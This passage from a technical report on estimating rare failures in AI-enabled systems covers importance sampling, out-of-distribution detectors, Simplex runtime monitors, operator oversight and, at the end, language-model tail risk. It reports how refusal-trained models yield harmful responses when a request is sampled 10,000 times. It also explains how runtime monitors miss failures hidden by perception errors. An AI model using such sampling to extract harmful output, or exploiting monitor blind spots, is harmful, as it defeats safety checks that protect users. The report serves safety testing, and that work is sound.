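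For a worked case, suppose the helicopter tips over if a gust from the left at touchdown exceeds 4.75 standard deviations. With the 5-knot standard deviation used earlier, that is about 24 knots. If gusts follow a bell curve, the chance is 1.02 in a million. The team samples instead from a bell curve of the same width centred on 4.75, so that about half the simulated landings fail. For a gust of *z* standard deviations, the weight is

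*p*(*z*)/*q*(*z*) = e^(−4.75*z* + 4.75²/2).

| Sampled gust | Result | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | Lands safely | 0 |
| 4.8 | Tips over | 9.9 in a million |
| 5.2 | Tips over | 1.5 in a million |
| 6.0 | Tips over | 0.03 in a million |

The average contribution over many runs is 1.02 in a million, which is the correct value. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 540 runs, compared with roughly 100 million for plain simulation.

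This works so well because the team knew where to centre the samples. Owen's lecture slides *Monte Carlo* (2018) show that the perfect sampling distribution would produce only failures, each in proportion to its true probability. Every weight would then equal the probability of failure, so a single run would be enough, but constructing this distribution requires already knowing that probability.

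Exaggerating only the conditions that contribute to the failure works better than exaggerating all of them. Owen gives the example of a software project with ten tasks of random length, which takes about 18 days on average, and estimates the chance that it takes more than 70. He first sampled as if every task took four times as long. One of the 10,000 runs then carried 43% of the total weight, and by a standard formula the full set was only about as informative as five equally weighted runs. He next lengthened only the four tasks that determine the finishing date, and 200,000 runs gave a probability of 3.2 in 100,000 with an error of about 1%. For the helicopter, this would mean exaggerating the gusts but not the variation in crate colour.

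### How a sampler misses failures

Suppose the helicopter also tips over in a gust from the right of more than 4.75 standard deviations. The true probability of failure is now 2.03 in a million. A team that still centres its samples on strong gusts from the left has about a 1 in 10²¹ chance per run of drawing one of the new failures. After 1,000 runs it will report about 1.0 in a million, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.2, and more runs will narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

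The estimate is still mathematically correct on average, because one of those impossible-looking draws would carry a weight of at least 500 trillion, but in practice no team will ever see one. Examining the weights wouldn't help either, since a failure that the team never sampled has no weight. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), on language models, calls this problem "under-coverage". Automatic methods can cause it too. In one of Owen's examples, failure occurs if either of two variables exceeds 6, and a popular method that adjusts its sampling after each round moves towards one variable, misses the other and gives about half the true probability.

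A team can limit the damage from a huge weight by drawing some of its runs, perhaps a tenth, from the ordinary profile, so that no weight can exceed 10. But this mixture is very unlikely to find the missing failure. With 1,000 runs, only 100 would be ordinary landings, and the chance that any of them includes the overlooked gust from the right is about 1 in 10,000. If one did, it would raise the estimate to about 1 in 100.

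It is more useful to search for failures first and then give each kind its own share of the samples. In the gust case, half the runs could centre on each side. Owen mentions a study of electrical grids that had to deal with about 5,000 ways to fail. In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, the assurance company DNV similarly recommends finding the likely failure region, concentrating tests there and then certifying the resulting probability. The underlying paper, *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), provides error guarantees that hold for a limited number of runs. Such guarantees generally depend on an upper limit on the weights, and a sampler that almost ignores one kind of failure has no useful limit.

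### Subset simulation

*Subset simulation* reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones, and it doesn't require the team to know in advance where the failures are. Zuev illustrates this with coin tosses. Twenty heads in a row is rare, but each further head has a probability of one half once the previous ones have come up, and multiplying the twenty halves gives the probability of the whole run.

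Suppose the helicopter has to land beside a radio mast, and gusts push it sideways as it descends. The program simulates 1,000 random landings and keeps the 100 that came closest to the mast, all of them within 50 metres. It then makes small random changes to the wind in those 100 landings to produce 900 new ones. It accepts changes towards more likely winds but only some towards less likely ones, and it rejects any landing that stays more than 50 metres away. The resulting 1,000 landings represent the landings in the profile that come within 50 metres of the mast. The closest 100 of those define the next level.

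| Level | Closest distance to the mast | Chance, given the previous level | Chance per landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within 50 metres | 0.1 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | Within 40 metres | 0.1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | Within 30 metres | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | Within 20 metres | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | Within 10 metres | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 6 | Collision | 0.1 | 1 in a million |

If the levels are independent, the squared relative errors add up. Each level contributes (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009, so the total relative error is

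√(6 × 0.009) ≈ 23%.

The program needs 1,000 runs for the first level and 900 for each of the other five, or 5,500 in all. Plain simulation would need about 18.5 million runs for the same precision. Using the same formula, Bect and colleagues calculate that reaching a 10% error takes 29,700 runs instead of 100 million.

Using one tenth per level is a compromise between the number of levels and the number of runs in each. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) explains that a smaller fraction means fewer levels but more runs per level. Bect and colleagues cite an analysis in which fractions from 0.1 to 0.3 work nearly equally well.

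The 23% is optimistic because the landings that the program makes by slightly altering earlier ones resemble each other. Like repeated runs of one scene, they count as fewer independent trials. The team can easily check this by repeating the whole procedure 20 times with different random numbers and seeing how much the answers vary.

The standard method has a more serious weakness that repetition will not reveal. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) notes that the method assumes the intermediate regions gradually take on the shape of the failure region. Drifting towards a mast in the wind fits this assumption, because an aircraft that nearly hits the mast in one gust will hit it in a slightly stronger one. But suppose that in a certain light the landing-site model does not detect the mast at all. The aircraft then either detects the mast and stays 100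 metres away, or flies straight into it. No near misses lead the program towards these collisions, so all 20 repetitions could give similar figures that omit them.

Estimation is difficult when a system can fail in several ways, even if each has its own near misses, because the program can follow the near misses toward one kind of failure and miss the others. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports that estimates become less stable in such cases. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with a mixture of sampling distributions. This method gave accurate results in numerical examples with failure probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The army's threshold is ten times lower than the smallest of these probabilities.

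For a detailed flight simulator, 5,500 runs may still be too many. Bect and colleagues therefore fit a statistical approximation to the runs already made and use it to choose the next ones. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) notes that such approximations also commonly guide importance sampling. They save runs by assuming that nearby conditions give similar results, the assumption that learned models are most likely to break.

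### Extrapolating from near misses

*Extreme value theory* lets analysts estimate the probability of an event more extreme than any in their data. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. Analysts can apply it to data from real flights as well as simulated ones.

The central result, which Balkema, de Haan and Pickands proved in the 1970s, concerns the amounts by which measurements exceed a high cut-off. For a wide class of distributions, these excesses approximately follow one family of curves, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The chance that a measurement exceeds the cut-off by more than *y*, given that it exceeds it at all, is about

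(1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*),

where *σ* sets the scale and *ξ* the shape. When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/*σ*), and each further metre reduces the chance by the same factor. A positive *ξ* gives a heavier tail, in which extreme values are more common. If *ξ* is negative, there is a limit that no measurement can pass.

Suppose the fleet makes 10,000 landings in a year beside masts like the one above, and 100 of them come within 40 metres. The analysts take the shortfall below 40 metres as the excess, which averages 4.3 metres. A collision is a shortfall of 40 metres, far beyond anything in the data. With only 100 close approaches, the standard error of *ξ* is about 0.1, so if the best estimate is zero, the true value could easily be anywhere in this table.

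| Shape *ξ* | Estimated chance of a collision per landing |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | Zero (the aircraft never comes within about 14 metres) |
| −0.1 | About 1 in 8 billion |
| 0 | 1 in a million |
| 0.1 | About 9 in a million |
| 0.2 | About 25 in a million |

A report that gave only the middle row would be badly misleading. A statement about approaches within 30 metres, based on the same data, would be much safer because about ten of the 10,000 landings will have come that close.

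Extrapolation is justified when the extreme event arises in the same way as the near misses and differs only in degree. Wind pushing an aircraft towards a mast probably qualifies, at least over a modest distance. The analysts should also check that the estimate stays about the same when they raise the cut-off, and that the close approaches do not all come from one stormy week. Extrapolation is not justified when the model fails to detect a mast, because close approaches in high wind provide no information about how often the model overlooks a mast in calm air. The Department of Defense's warning that large errors in many learned models follow no predictable distribution is especially relevant here.

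### Dense reinforcement learning for automated driving

Importance sampling is harder in traffic than in a single gust, because dozens of drivers each make a new choice every fraction of a second. Changing all their behaviour would ruin the weights, as in Owen's software project. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues therefore changed as little as possible. The surrounding cars in their simulator normally follow a statistical model of human driving built from recorded traffic. When a crash is possible, the program picks the most dangerous nearby car, and a neural network sets the probability that this car makes a hostile move, such as cutting in. The program then weights each crash by how likely the whole sequence of moves would have been in ordinary traffic.

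Feng and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, with a reward derived from the error of the final estimate. A crash with a larger weight reduces the reward more, which helps keep the network from making plausible crashes too rare in the sample. Ordinary training failed because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and gives the network nothing to learn from. They therefore deleted the uneventful moments and joined up the rest, which is what "dense" refers to. This removed 99.8% of the time steps in the basic highway experiment.

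They counted the tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway track, virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 | About 160,000 times |
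| Real car on an urban track, virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 | About 180,000 times |

The evidence is best for the first row, because Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million episodes of ordinary traffic and the two crash rates agreed. At the rate they measured, those episodes contained only about 37 crashes, so the check is rough, but few studies of rare events have any such check. Checking the last two rows would take 25 million track tests with a real car, which is impractical. An estimate from 117 tests can also look precise even if the tests include no example of a failure that the trained traffic rarely or never produces.

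This danger arose in another version of their own method, in which the network learned from traffic it was controlling. The final estimate of the crash rate was too low, even though crashes had become more frequent during training, an apparent sign of progress. The version used for the table learned from traffic controlled by a fixed set of rules. The table counts only tests, not the computation used to train the network. The simulation varied only road layouts and other vehicles, with no rain or snow.

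The same Michigan group has since built larger simulations and used them to test Autoware, an open-source driving system. *TeraSim* (2025) reports 4.16 crashes per thousand miles over about 6,000 test episodes, about 2,000 times its figure for human drivers. The simulation gave Autoware the true positions of everything around the vehicle, so the estimate excludes perception errors. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a third-party test based on the same approach in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. The companion *Part II* (2026) reports 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human figure. More than half of the apparent improvement relative to human drivers comes from a change in the human baseline, which rose from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles.

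These results are useful for judging Autoware but not very informative about rare failures. A system that crashes every 330 miles doesn't need importance sampling, since plain simulation of about 33,000 miles would measure its crash rate to within 10%. The harder test is a system that crashes about as rarely as human drivers do. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used adaptive stress testing and a diffusion-based sampler on a commercial self-driving truck system. Both methods found failures where plain simulation found none, though finding failures is a smaller achievement than estimating how often they happen.

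Liu and colleagues also choose dangerous moments by estimating how likely a human-like driver would be to crash, but a driving system may fail at moments that people handle easily. The program leaves those moments at their ordinary frequency, so the estimated failure rate remains correct on average. However, testers find these failures no faster than they would in ordinary testing and may never see them. The paper also cites a finding that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

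### How far the profile can move the answer

All these methods estimate the probability of failure *under an assumed operational profile*. The profile appears in every weight as *p*(*x*), and teams know it least well for rare conditions because they have few observations of them. In the gust example, small changes in the assumed wind lead to very different estimates.

| Assumed distribution of gusts | Chance of a gust from the left above 24 knots |
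|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 4.5 knots | 0.07 in a million |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 5 knots | 1.0 in a million |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 5.5 knots | 7.9 in a million |
| Heavier-tailed curve (Student's *t*, 10 degrees of freedom), standard deviation 5 knots | 170 in a million |

If gusts follow a bell curve, 200 independent measurements would still leave the standard deviation uncertain by about 10% either way, a range that includes the first three rows. The measurements would contain hardly any gusts beyond three standard deviations, so they would give little basis for ruling out the fourth row. More simulated landings can't reduce this uncertainty, but more wind records can, preferably from several winters.

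Driving simulators have the same problem. Liu and colleagues model human error by giving each driver a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle. They then adjust the probabilities of the different errors, by up to a factor of two per round, until the simulated crashes match Michigan's records. The final simulated human crash rate is 2.93 per million miles, compared with 3.00 in reality. This agreement is reassuring, but it partly results from the adjustment. Different mixtures of errors could produce the same number of human crashes but pose different risks to an automated car, which might cope well with sudden lane changes and badly with drivers who run red lights.

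A team should therefore report a range of failure probabilities across plausible profiles. Owen shows that analysts can reuse the same runs for a different profile by replacing *p*(*x*) in the weights, as long as the new profile puts little probability on conditions that the runs hardly covered.

Suppose that in the simulations the helicopter strikes 1 in 5,000 of the people on landing sites in clear air, and 1 in 100 in dust or snow. The army expects dust or snow on 5% of landings, but judging by weather records, the figure could be anywhere from 2% in a mild year to 15% in a bad one. The cameras at the outposts recorded somebody on the site in 1 landing per 1,000, with an upper limit of 1.7 per 1,000.

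| Landings in dust or snow | Strikes per million landings, person on the site in 1 per 1,000 | Strikes per million landings, person on the site in 1.7 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 5% | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 15% | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The team would report a best estimate of 0.7 per million and a plausible range of 0.4 to 2.8, before adding the simulation error. The best estimate meets the army's threshold, but half of the estimates in the table do not. Reducing the simulation error from 23% to 10% would barely affect this conclusion, but a better count of people on landing sites might change it.

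The team can also work out what share of landings can be in dust or snow before the helicopter fails to meet the threshold. If a person is on the site in one landing per thousand, the limit is about 8%. At the higher estimate of how often a person is there, it is about 4%. The army cannot predict next winter's weather, but it can count landings in dust or snow and stop making them when the fleet reaches the limit.

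## Testing the response to conditions nobody planned for

Testers can find out what the helicopter does when its laser scanner stops returning usable readings, even if they don't know everything that could cause this. They can't stage a landing on the new marking foam because they haven't heard of it, and no estimate of the helicopter's failure probability includes it. But fog, a dirty lens or a failed laser could have much the same effect as the foam, so one test of that effect covers several causes, including some that nobody has listed.

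Testers can likewise check how a system responds to a whole class of surprises without knowing which one will occur. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called SAIL-ON that sorted surprises into eight classes. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) applied these classes to a simulated air strike. The classes would apply to the helicopter as follows.

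| What is new | Helicopter example |
|---|---|
| Objects | Outposts mark sites with foam |
| Agents | An enemy drone hovers near the site |
| Actions | Soldiers start unloading before the rotors stop |
| Relations between things | The outpost stores fuel drums beside the site |
| Interactions | Two helicopters approach the same site |
| Rules | A new order bans landing lights at night |
| Other people's goals | Villagers who used to keep away now want the cargo |
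| Events | A flood covers the usual sites |

In the simulated strike, an AI agent sends a fighter to destroy an ammunition store while avoiding two missile launchers. Testers then increase the missiles' range. The agent does not detect the change and keeps sending aircraft until the missiles have destroyed them too. Chadwick and colleagues also propose testing each surprise at several levels, such as missile ranges of around 50, 55 and 60 kilometres, to see how large a change the agent can handle.

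The agent gets 1 point for completing the mission, half a point for aborting it and none for failing. The half point sensibly rewards an agent for aborting in time. But a helicopter that always turned back would average 0.5, the same as one that delivered its cargo half the time and crashed the other half, so the army should report how often each of the three outcomes occurs.

### From noticing to recovering

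A good response to a surprise has up to five stages, and testers can measure each one.

| Stage | What the helicopter should do | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Raise an alarm | Share of surprises detected; false alarms; delay |
| Limit | Stop descending and keep away from people | Lowest height and closest distance to a person after the fault |
| Fall back | Let a simpler controller climb to a safe height | Share of climbs completed without damage |
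| Hand over | Tell the operations desk what is wrong | Time until the operator gives a correct command |
| Recover | Land elsewhere or fly home | Cargo delivered; time until the aircraft is fit to fly again |

If each stage works 95% of the time and the stages are independent, all five work only 77% of the time. A test of the alarm alone would miss most of these failures.

Testers should also record the final outcome, because a system can cope with a change it never notices, or notice one and still fail. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes a SAIL-ON test in which a program played Monopoly against three simpler programs. An independent evaluator changed something during one game in each series of 100 and kept the change for the remaining games. The program won 76% of games without any change. In the hard version of one kind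 of change, its detection score was 48% and it won only 29% of games, little more than the 25% an average player would win in a four-player game. For another kind, its detection score was 32%, but it won 82% of games.

### Data the developers never see

The Department of Defense's manual on AI-enabled systems distinguishes four datasets. Developers train a model on the training set and adjust its settings with the validation set. They share a third set with the testers so that both measure the finished model in the same way. The fourth, the *independent test dataset*, has no items in common with the other three, and the developers never receive it. It must represent real operations, include out-of-distribution examples and allow for erroneous inputs. The data can be real, synthetic or both.

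A test set that is representative of real operations will contain very few surprises. Judging from the fleet's log, about 4 landings in 10,000 bring a new kind of surprise, so 10,000 representative scenes would include about four, too few to measure how well the landing-site model handles them. If the team adds 500 unfamiliar scenes, and the model correctly assesses 99% of the ordinary scenes but only 40% of the unfamiliar ones, its overall accuracy will still be 96%. The team should therefore report accuracy on the two groups separately.

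A secret dataset also becomes a less reliable test with repeated use, even if the developers see only their scores. Suppose the contractor submits 12 monthly versions, all with a true accuracy of 40% on unfamiliar scenes. If their errors are independent, the best of the 12 will score about 44% by luck, and the contractor may believe it has made progress. The Department of Defense wants the dataset to grow over time, which would help. The team could also keep some scenes unused until the contractor has chosen its final version.

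### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An *out-of-distribution detector* gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it is and raises an alarm above a cut-off. Some detectors use the model's own confidence, on the theory that a model is less sure of itself when an input is strange. Others measure how far the input lies from the training data. For a single measurement, a standard distance score is

((*x* − *μ*)/*σ*)²,

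where *μ* is the average in the training data and *σ* is the standard deviation. If the roughness of the ground averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a site with a roughness of 18 scores 16. Versions for many measurements also account for correlations between them, and they often use the activity inside the neural network instead of the raw image.

Lowering the cut-off catches more surprises but causes more false alarms. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) measured this trade-off for 22 methods in *ICONIC-444*, using pictures from an industrial sorting machine. They trained models to recognise certain foods, then showed them other things. The best method missed the following shares of these.

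| Unfamiliar images | Missed when it rejects 5% of familiar images | Missed when it rejects 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Other foods | 36% | 55% |
| Non-food objects, such as glass and stones | 20% | 37% |
| Unrelated public photographs | 0% | 0% |
| Simulated camera faults and corrupted data | 0.4% | 2.4% |

The method was best at detecting gross faults and worst at detecting things that resembled the training data. Not all of the errors were understandable. When the familiar items were almonds, one model accepted 91% of wood pellets at the 5% setting. General photographs are no easier. At the same setting, a newer method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) missed 61% of test images of unfamiliar but similar objects and 18% of images of textures.

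Suppose the helicopter's detector does as well as the best method did on similar foods and checks each of the fleet's 10,000 landings once. Four of those landings contain a new surprise.

| Familiar scenes rejected | False alarms per year | Surprises detected, out of 4 | Alarms per genuine surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 2.6 | 195 |
| 1% | 100 | 1.8 | 56 |

One needless abort per hundred landings would be tolerable. But the aircraft repeats its checks until touchdown. With one check a second during a 40-second descent, a 1% false alarm rate per check gives

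1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33%

per approach if the checks are independent. About 11% of deliveries would then fail after two approaches, more than twice the 5% that the army allows in clear air. Successive images resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower, but the team has to measure false alarms per approach instead of per image. It could also require several alarms in a row before an abort, at the cost of a later response.

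Delay can make an otherwise good detector useless. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) added nine kinds of fault to a simulated lunar lander and compared eight detectors. It measured how often a detector gave a faulty moment a higher score than a normal one, where 50% is chance. The best detector for each fault reached 99.9% for random sensor noise, but only 70% when the lander received old sensor readings and 64% when the main engine responded abnormally. The detector with the best average result was also the slowest to raise an alarm. When the whole lander responded abnormally to its controls, this detector reached 93% but took an average of 297 of the 334 remaining steps to raise the alarm. Another reached 90% and took 27 steps. The slow detector's cut-off for raising an alarm was the highest score seen in a set of normal flights. A lower cut-off might have made it faster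 but would have caused more false alarms.

How unfamiliar an input is also gives only a rough guide to whether the model will make a mistake. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), a study of runway detection, separates three jobs that a monitor can do: checking whether the aircraft is within its operating envelope, whether an image is unlike the training data, and whether the model is likely to be wrong. A monitor that checks only for unfamiliar images might raise an alarm over a new colour of supply crate that the model handles correctly, but stay silent when the model misses a soldier crouching on wet gravel, because that image looks familiar. The team should therefore also count how many of the model's errors the monitor detects.

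### Breaking things on purpose

Some unexpected events start inside the system. In *failure path testing*, testers follow a sequence of events that could end in failure and check how the system handles each step. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems lists lost or slow networks, crashed software and exhausted memory among the conditions to try. It recommends checking whether the system records the error, retries, switches to an alternative or loses its functions gradually instead of all at once.

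For example, the flight computer might respond to a failed camera by restarting it, which takes eight seconds. If the aircraft keeps descending at 3 metres per second, it drops 24 metres without a picture. The restart would succeed in a test at a height of 100 metres, but at 20 metres the aircraft would reach the ground before the camera restarted. The team must therefore vary when each fault occurs, and it can use a covering array to combine faults with heights and weather.

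*Fuzz testing* feeds a system large numbers of random or malformed inputs. A program might send the flight computer images that are half black, messages dated tomorrow, or scanner readings with negative distances. The test can run on a bench, without an aircraft. Testers don't have to work out the best landing site in each scene, which avoids one of the usual difficulties of automated testing. The computer passes if it keeps running, reports the fault and does not land based on invalid data.

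The results for corrupted images suggest that nonsense data is relatively easy to recognise. Faults that produce plausible data are more dangerous. If the camera's pictures arrive two seconds late, each one looks normal, but a soldier running at 5 metres per second has already covered 10 metres, the whole of the required safety distance. The team should therefore delay, freeze and slightly shift real sensor data, as well as corrupting it. For some of these faults, a simple remedy, such as rejecting any image with an old time stamp, may work better than a learned detector.

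The Department of Defense acknowledges that mapping every failure path in a complex system is difficult, and it advises automating these tests where possible.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

Runtime assurance limits the harm from a surprise even if nobody can explain it. Its usual form is the *Simplex architecture*, which engineers originally proposed as a way to test new controllers safely. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts:

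- a high-performance controller, which may be a learned model and has no guarantee of safety
- a simple safe controller, which can keep the system out of danger
- a monitor, which decides which of the two is in charge

Engineers can verify the simple controller because it does so little. On the helicopter, it might only level the aircraft and climb. The monitor has to switch while there is still room for the climb to work. If the aircraft descends at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and then slows at a rate *a*, it needs a height of

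*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

Suppose the monitor and engines together take 1.5 seconds to react, and the aircraft can slow its descent by 1.5 metres per second each second. At a descent rate of 3 metres per second, it needs 7.5 metres to stop descending. If a downdraught increases the rate to 5 metres per second, it needs almost 16 metres, so a monitor that forced a climb at 15 metres would act too late. The real limit also depends on wind, load and slope. The Department of Defense says that defining such a boundary and checking it in real time is a significant challenge.

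To test the arrangement, the team needs a faulty controller. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) recommends this approach for *backdoor attacks*, in which an enemy tampers with the training data so that a hidden trigger later makes the model fail. Testers can't try every possible trigger, so they should make the model fail through a simulated attack and check that the monitor detects it. The helicopter's team could install a model that rates every site as firm and empty, then measure how often the monitor stops the landing.

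This safeguard depends on what the monitor can perceive. If the monitor calculates the distance to the nearest person from the landing-site model's output, it will also miss any soldier the model misses. It will then allow the landing, and the simple controller will not take over. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes runtime assurance as meant to allow high performance only while the assumptions behind it hold. Perception errors can hide the fact that those assumptions have failed.

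Researchers have begun to add checks on perception. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the architecture to perception and favours combining different kinds of algorithm or sensor, because copies of one design tend to share its faults. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) tests a monitor for aircraft that find the runway by camera. The landing system predicts where several points on the runway appear in the image, and the monitor measures how well those points fit together. The monitor could distinguish normal cases from ones in which the researchers had placed the predicted far end of the runway 184 metres short of its true position. This works because a runway has a known shape. There is no similar pattern for where a soldier may be lying, so the helicopter would need a separate sensor, such as a thermal camera, to check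 for people.

Falling back can also endanger the mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most work on runtime monitors focuses on protecting the vehicle. It proposes also checking whether a command leaves the mission achievable within the remaining budget. The helicopter has fuel for two approaches, so if a monitor makes it hover for several minutes to protect it from a doubtful site, it may be unable to deliver or even return.

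### The operator's part in the response

Many safety arguments assume that a person will step in when the AI fails. In *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) say that testers generally do not check this assumption effectively, and often ignore the possibility that a person will overrule the AI when it is right. They add that an AI with 95% reliability can perform worse in practice than one with 90% if people find its errors harder to correct. For example, if operators correct a tenth of the first system's errors and seven-tenths of the second's, combined reliability is 95.5% with the first and 97% with the second.

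The Department of Defense's manual requires testers to evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Suppose the army gives soldiers at the outposts a radio with an abort button. A tester could have the aircraft continue towards a dummy and record when a soldier notices, when he presses the button and whether the aircraft climbs in time. If the error becomes visible at a height of 15 metres, the aircraft is five seconds from the ground at its normal speed. It needs the last 7.5 metres to stop, so the soldier has two and a half seconds to notice the error and press the button. The test should also include ordinary landings, to count how often soldiers press the button needlessly.

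A computer program can repeat an unexpected event thousands of times, but Helmer and colleagues expect tens of human participants at best for most systems. If 30 soldiers all react in time, the 95% upper limit on their failure rate is still almost 10%. Giving each soldier ten trials would not solve the problem, because a soldier who has seen one failure will watch for the next. The team should therefore report first trials separately. It can also use computer runs to find the few cases in which a person's reaction matters most, and test participants only on those.

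*From Awareness to Intent* (2026) summarises several experiments with drivers on *silent failures*, in which driving automation stops working properly without warning. After lane-keeping failed silently, drivers busy with something else responded more slowly and left their lane more often. In another experiment, drivers braked later and had worse takeovers than in manual driving. Showing the car's planned path on the windscreen improved takeovers, probably because drivers could see the mistake before the car made it. For the helicopter, a light projected onto the chosen landing site might help in the same way.

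In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a simulated car headed for a motorcycle without any warning. But the researchers had told participants that the automation might misdetect objects and cause collisions, and every automated trial included such a failure. This is a reasonable way to study how people exercise control, but the results probably overestimate how well they would react after months of faultless driving.

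Supervising several machines makes the task harder. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), on uncrewed ships, cites a controlled study in which operators performed worse when they supervised three vessels. It reports no known published demonstration that one person can supervise several vessels acceptably in realistic conditions. The paper's system proposes a cautious manoeuvre after an alert to give the operator time to take over. Similarly, if a helicopter has enough fuel, climbing to a safe height and hovering for 20 seconds would give an operator at the base more time than the soldier with the button has.

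### Whether an invented surprise is a surprise

Somebody thought of every event in such a test programme beforehand, so the tests may show only how the system copes with what its designers expected. A contractor who knows that the army will block the laser scanner can add a rule for a blocked scanner. The aircraft will then pass the test without having any general ability to deal with surprises.

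Testing effects instead of causes partly answers this objection. If the foam makes the scanner's readings disappear, a test with a blocked scanner was a fair test of the response, even though nobody had foreseen the foam. But the foam might return a clean, steady signal that looks like firm ground. No readings would be missing, so the rule for a blocked scanner would not apply. Chadwick and colleagues accept that their eight classes may not cover every kind of novelty.

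Independent testers help because they don't share the designers' assumptions about what the aircraft will meet and have less reason to avoid testing its weaknesses. DARPA funded the evaluator in the Monopoly trials separately from the program's developers. But testers who trained at the same schools and read the same accident reports as the designers will tend to invent similar surprises. The army could add people with different experience, such as supply sergeants or a pilot who has flown in the region where the helicopter will operate.

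Held-back scenarios show whether a system can respond safely to cases its developers didn't prepare for. Suppose the helicopter responds safely to 18 of 20 surprises that the army described in advance, but to only 10 of 20 that it kept secret. If the two groups were equally difficult, the gap suggests that the contractor prepared for the surprises it knew about. Even with a perfect score on the secret group, the failure rate could plausibly still be as high as about 14%, and that limit would apply only to the kinds of surprises those testers invent.

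Real surprises from other systems are a harder check of the test plan, because nobody on the team made them up. The army could collect 40 from the records of crewed helicopters and delivery drones, and ask people who did not write the plan how many produce an effect it already includes. If the answer is 34, the plan would have covered 85% of them. The team could then add the effects of the other six to its tests, such as a false but steady scanner signal. The 85% is an estimate based on past events, and will be too high if the helicopter's learned model reacts to things that no pilot or older drone would have noticed.

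## Rare failures in language models and AI agents

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, answer billions of queries a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. At that scale, failures that a test would almost certainly miss become routine. If a model gives a dangerous response to one query in a million, 100 million queries will produce about 100 dangerous responses, but a test of 10,000 queries has only a 1% chance of producing one.

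The army's threshold of one person struck per million landings allows the fleet about one accident in a century. At the same rate, a chatbot that answers a billion queries a day would fail 1,000 times a day. A failure threshold for a language model therefore means little unless it is stated with a number of queries.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A language model writes its response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same query can therefore produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful response once.

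Angell and colleagues measured this with 313 harmful requests and five models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. They first generated one response from each model to each request by always choosing the most probable token, then randomly sampled 10,000 responses per request.

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded with one response | Harmful requests that succeeded at least once in 10,000 |
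|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged which responses were harmful, and over so many responses even a small error rate can distort the results. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would report at least one harmful response for 63% of requests, even if the tested model were perfectly safe. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's responses. Still, people should read a sample of the flagged responses before anyone relies on the right-hand column.

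### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, fed random strings of tokens to three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often each would rank a particular token first. The models were small enough to check these estimates against probabilities measured on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs, so plain sampling would almost never have produced the chosen token.

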